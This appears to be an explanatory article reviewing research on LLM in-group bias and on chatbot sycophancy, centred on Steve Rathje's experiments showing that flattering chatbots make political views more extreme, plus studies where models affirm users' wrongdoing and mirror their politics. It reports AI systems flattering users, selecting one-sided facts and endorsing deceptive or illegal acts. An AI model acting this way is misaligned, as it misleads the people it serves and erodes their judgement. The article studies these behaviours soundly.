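In classic experiments on social identity, people favoured the group they were put in, even when the groups were based only on which of two painters they preferred. An LLM completing "We are" has no such group to favour. A commentary in the same journal, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, offers a simpler explanation of the pattern, that models are likely to absorb human prejudices as they learn to predict human writing.

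Hu and his co-authors present their method as a simple test of a model's overall tendency and warn against using it to judge single sentences. To rule out other explanations, they tried ten alternative ways of scoring sentiment, which gave broadly similar results. In the preprint, when they controlled for the topic of each sentence, 44 of 51 models still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility. They also named particular groups, with openings such as "As women, we are", and again found similar ratios. This is the most direct answer to the objection, but they tested it only with the smallest GPT-2.

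The study is therefore strong evidence that many LLMs write more warmly after "we" than after "they", much as people do, but weaker evidence that a model would treat a real group unfairly, for instance when summarising a political dispute.

### Chatbots and newer models

Chatbots matter more to the public than base models. Most chatbots in the study had odds ratios below 2, and some showed no reliable bias. Further training probably reduced bias, since models with instruction training showed less hostility than their base versions, and models trained on human preferences tended to show less of both biases. However, the researchers gave the preference-tuned models a longer prompt that included a random web sentence, while the base models got only the opening words. The prompt alone can change the result, as Google's text-bison, which could answer both prompts, showed more of both biases with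 the longer one.

The researchers also took 25,395 "We are" and "They are" sentences from two public collections of real conversations between users and chatbots. The LLMs' sentences showed both biases, and the users' sentences were considerably more hostile. These results are harder to interpret than the experiments because a model may write "They are" in a story or speech that a user requested, so the sentence may reflect the request more than the model. The people in these collections also may not be typical users.

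The main study covered only English, but Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, found a related pattern in ChatGPT across six languages. When they gave it an individualistic persona in English, German and French, it was more negative about collectivist values than positive about individualist ones. A collectivist persona in Chinese, Japanese and Korean produced a similar pattern. This study is closer to a test of identity because the researchers assigned the chatbot an identity.

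The 77 models are now as dated as the GPT versions in the text-analysis study, so their odds ratios can't be assumed to apply to current chatbots. Greater size alone seems unlikely to have removed the bias, since larger models in the same family were, if anything, very slightly more hostile. Training on human preferences may have reduced it further, but Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot with this training can still favour a side when a user assigns it one.

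## Flattering chatbots and Rathje's public views on AI

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate its user excessively. Companies partly cause it by training models on human ratings, because people often rate agreeable answers highly. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. The company acknowledged that some versions had been "overly flattering or agreeable", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

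Rathje has tested whether a chatbot that agrees with people makes their political opinions more extreme, whereas much of the public worry is about users with delusions or in a personal crisis. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a September 2025 preprint he wrote with Ye, Van Bavel and three others, reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total.

### The three experiments

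The 1,083 Americans in the first experiment came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again.

In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) describes how the researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to validate and affirm the participant's perspective. Another talked to a disagreeable chatbot, instructed to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third talked to an unprompted chatbot, which received no instructions from the researchers. The control group's chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

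The control group helps account for people changing their answers just because they were asked twice. But it can't rule out that thinking about gun control for a few minutes hardens people's views, whatever the chatbot writes. The unprompted group helps with that, because its participants also discussed gun control, but with a chatbot that hadn't been told to flatter them.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people and a newer model, GPT-5. To check that the first result wasn't limited to guns, the researchers assigned each person to discuss abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. They also measured how much people engaged with the chatbot.

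A flattering chatbot both tells people they are right and gives them reasons to think so. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tried to separate the two. The researchers dropped the unprompted chatbot and made two versions each of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, one that gave facts about the topic and one that only validated or disagreed. They used GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini so the results would not depend on one company's model.

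### How far opinions moved

Attitude extremity is the distance between a person's stated opinion and the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone at 70 and someone at 30 both have an extremity of 20. The measure doesn't include direction, so a person who moves from 60 to 20 counts as more extreme even though they changed sides.

The sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, according to Tech Policy Press. The disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small. If the points refer to a scale like the one above, a supporter of gun control who started at 70 would end up near 73 after flattery and near 68 after disagreement. But participants had only one short conversation, on a subject where many must have heard the main arguments before.

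Some press coverage said instead that the disagreeable chatbots made no difference compared with the control group. According to the preprint's abstract, however, they reduced both extremity and certainty. This reduction doesn't seem to be a later correction, since Tech Policy Press reported the 2.28-point drop in October 2025, weeks after the preprint came out. The coverage may have relied on a single experiment or outcome in which the difference was too small to detect.

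The work apparently remains a preprint. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a November 2026 paper on how people judge sycophantic AI in everyday tasks, still cites the preprint's first version, and no journal version had been found by early December. The figures could still change in review.

### One-sided facts

In the third experiment, the sycophantic chatbot that gave facts left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable chatbot that gave facts did. The researchers found no such difference between the two chatbots that gave no facts. They conclude that chatbots increase extremity mainly by selecting facts that support what the user already believes. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

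This comparison is between flattery and disagreement, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from supportive facts making people's views more extreme and how much from unwelcome facts making them more moderate. But if the conclusion is right, a chatbot can harden an opinion without stating anything false. Removing the compliments would make it less pleasant to use and might do little to change its effect on opinions.

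*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a reason why even a careful thinker would be vulnerable. By the usual rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true / chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a policy works, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A chatbot then describes a study that they would be twice as likely to come across if the policy worked than if it didn't. The odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second study like it raises them to 6 to 1, or about 86%. This reasoning is sound if the chatbot chose the studies without regard to the person's opinion. If it chose them because they agree with that opinion, the person would have seen favourable studies whether or not the policy worked, so their estimate should have stayed at 60%.

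The mistake is easy to make for anyone who doesn't know how the chatbot picks its evidence. Rathje's participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to give slanted responses. They also consistently preferred the sycophantic ones and chose to interact with them.

This makes sycophancy harder to fix than divisive posts in one respect. Most people say they dislike divisive posts, so a platform could improve by asking users what they want. But people who enjoy a sycophantic chatbot, choose it and think it is fair may ask for more of the same.

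The "overconfidence" in the preprint's title refers partly to how people saw themselves. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits, such as intelligence and empathy. One person's high rating may be accurate, but a short chat about politics does not make anyone more intelligent, so a rise in the flattered group compared with the others is decent evidence that flattery inflates self-ratings. People rated themselves just after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

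### Whether ordinary chatbots harden opinions

The researchers instructed their sycophantic chatbots to flatter, so the experiments can show what flattery does but not how much of it people encounter in everyday use. The unprompted chatbot is better evidence on that. Talking to it did not significantly increase attitude extremity, Tech Policy Press reports, although the researchers had predicted it would. The experiment could have missed a small effect, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no effect on opinions, let alone that it moderates them. But it is evidence against the broader claim that ordinary chatbots already make their users' politics more extreme.

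*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports worse results for ordinary models on a different task, in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An LLM without special instructions reduced their chances of finding the rule and raised their confidence in their guesses about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. In an everyday example from the paper's introduction, a chatbot will probably say yes whether it is asked if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

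Both results can be right. A model may have learned to give both sides of a famous controversy like gun control, but not to question a hunch about films or number patterns. If so, ordinary chatbots may be more dangerous when people discuss their own half-formed theories than when they discuss well-known party disputes.

Ordinary models also do badly at personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This is a relative figure, so if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict, choosing cases where human readers largely agreed that the poster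 was at fault. Scientific American reports that the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the deceptive, immoral or illegal acts that users described, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The team then tested how this affected 2,405 participants. Some read about a conflict and imagined being the person in it, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more eager to use the chatbot again. The comparison group got answers from a model instructed to be critical but polite, so, as in Rathje's third experiment, part of the difference may come from the criticism.

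The study measures how flattering the models are when nobody has told them to flatter, which Rathje's experiments don't do. It doesn't settle whether the models also flatter users about politics, because a model that sides with its user in a quarrel with a flatmate may still be even-handed about immigration.

The study also supports Rathje's explanation of how flattery works. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which is similar to leaving out the facts on the other side of a political argument. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that changing the chatbot's tone while keeping the content the same did not affect the results, according to Fortune (2026).

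Estimates of how common sycophancy is vary widely. Anthropic found it in 9% of the conversations it studied in which people asked Claude for personal guidance (Willison 2026, *Quoting Anthropic*). *SycEval*, a 2025 study of mathematical and medical questions, found it in 58% of cases, according to Tech Policy Press. The two studies measured different things. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge, among other things, whether Claude would push back and speak frankly. *SycEval* tested whether models changed their answers when a user objected, and its total includes cases where the user was right and the model should have changed its answer. Neither figure measures how often chatbots flatter people about politics.

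*AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT that its researchers repeated with xAI's Grok, found that the chatbots adopted the political framing of the person they were talking to. A study described by Penn State used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

GPT-4o talked only briefly with each of Rathje's participants and had no record of earlier conversations with them. A chatbot that stores months of someone's messages has much more information about that person, so the results from the unprompted condition may understate what happens to regular users. Dana Calacci of Penn State told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

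Longer experiments on people's opinions would help more than further short ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. One lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the American population. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. The studies concern personal life, not politics, but they show that researchers can follow the effects of flattery for weeks. Nobody knows yet whether Rathje's 2.68-point effect would grow over that time or fade within a day. His results also come from paid participants in a country with two hostile parties, and his own work on social media gives reason to doubt that they would hold everywhere.

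Some researchers question whether sycophancy is always harmful. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, compares it to advice from a friend, which people sometimes take better when it is kind. But softening a message can backfire when someone needs a blunt answer. Rathje's third experiment is compatible with the view that sycophancy is not always harmful, since validation without facts produced no detectable difference in how extreme participants' views were.

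### What Rathje says about AI

Rathje states his clearest public position on chatbot design in the preprint, which he wrote with five others. They argue that AI companies face a choice between engaging chatbots that "foster echo chambers" and less engaging ones that may be healthier for users and public debate. The incentive to favor engagement resembles the one Rathje describes on social media. The team also worries that people's preference for agreement will make it hard to introduce chatbots that open them to new perspectives.

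Their own results suggest that the choice is less stark. If one-sided facts harden opinions and validation makes a conversation enjoyable, a company could in principle build a friendly chatbot that still gives users both sides, though this may be difficult in practice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), researchers trained five models to sound warmer and found that this could make them less accurate. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that coughing "can sometimes provide relief". Lee's point about tone holds when researchers keep the content fixed, but training for a warmer tone can change the content too.

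The choice the preprint describes is for companies to make. Cheng and colleagues call more explicitly for regulation, describing sycophancy as an unregulated category of harm and proposing that auditors test models for it before release. Rathje did not make that proposal, though the two studies often appear together in the news.

Rathje has also discussed AI on podcasts. In *Psychology in the Age of AI with Steve Rathje* (Luttrell, 2026), he talked with the psychologist Andy Luttrell for an hour about virality and sycophancy. The remark that chatbots are "more agreeable than maybe they ought to be" comes from the episode's description and is not a quotation from Rathje. In On Wisdom's *The Wisdom Turing Test* (2025), he explained what current models can do and discussed the Turing test, which asks whether a person can tell a machine from a human in conversation. According to that episode's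 description, Igor, one of the hosts, is fascinated by how fast the line between human and machine reasoning is blurring.

Even so, Rathje recommends GPT to other psychologists as a research tool, and his disagreeable chatbots are a small demonstration that AI can make people's opinions less extreme. No public statement by him on catastrophic risk from AI has been found.
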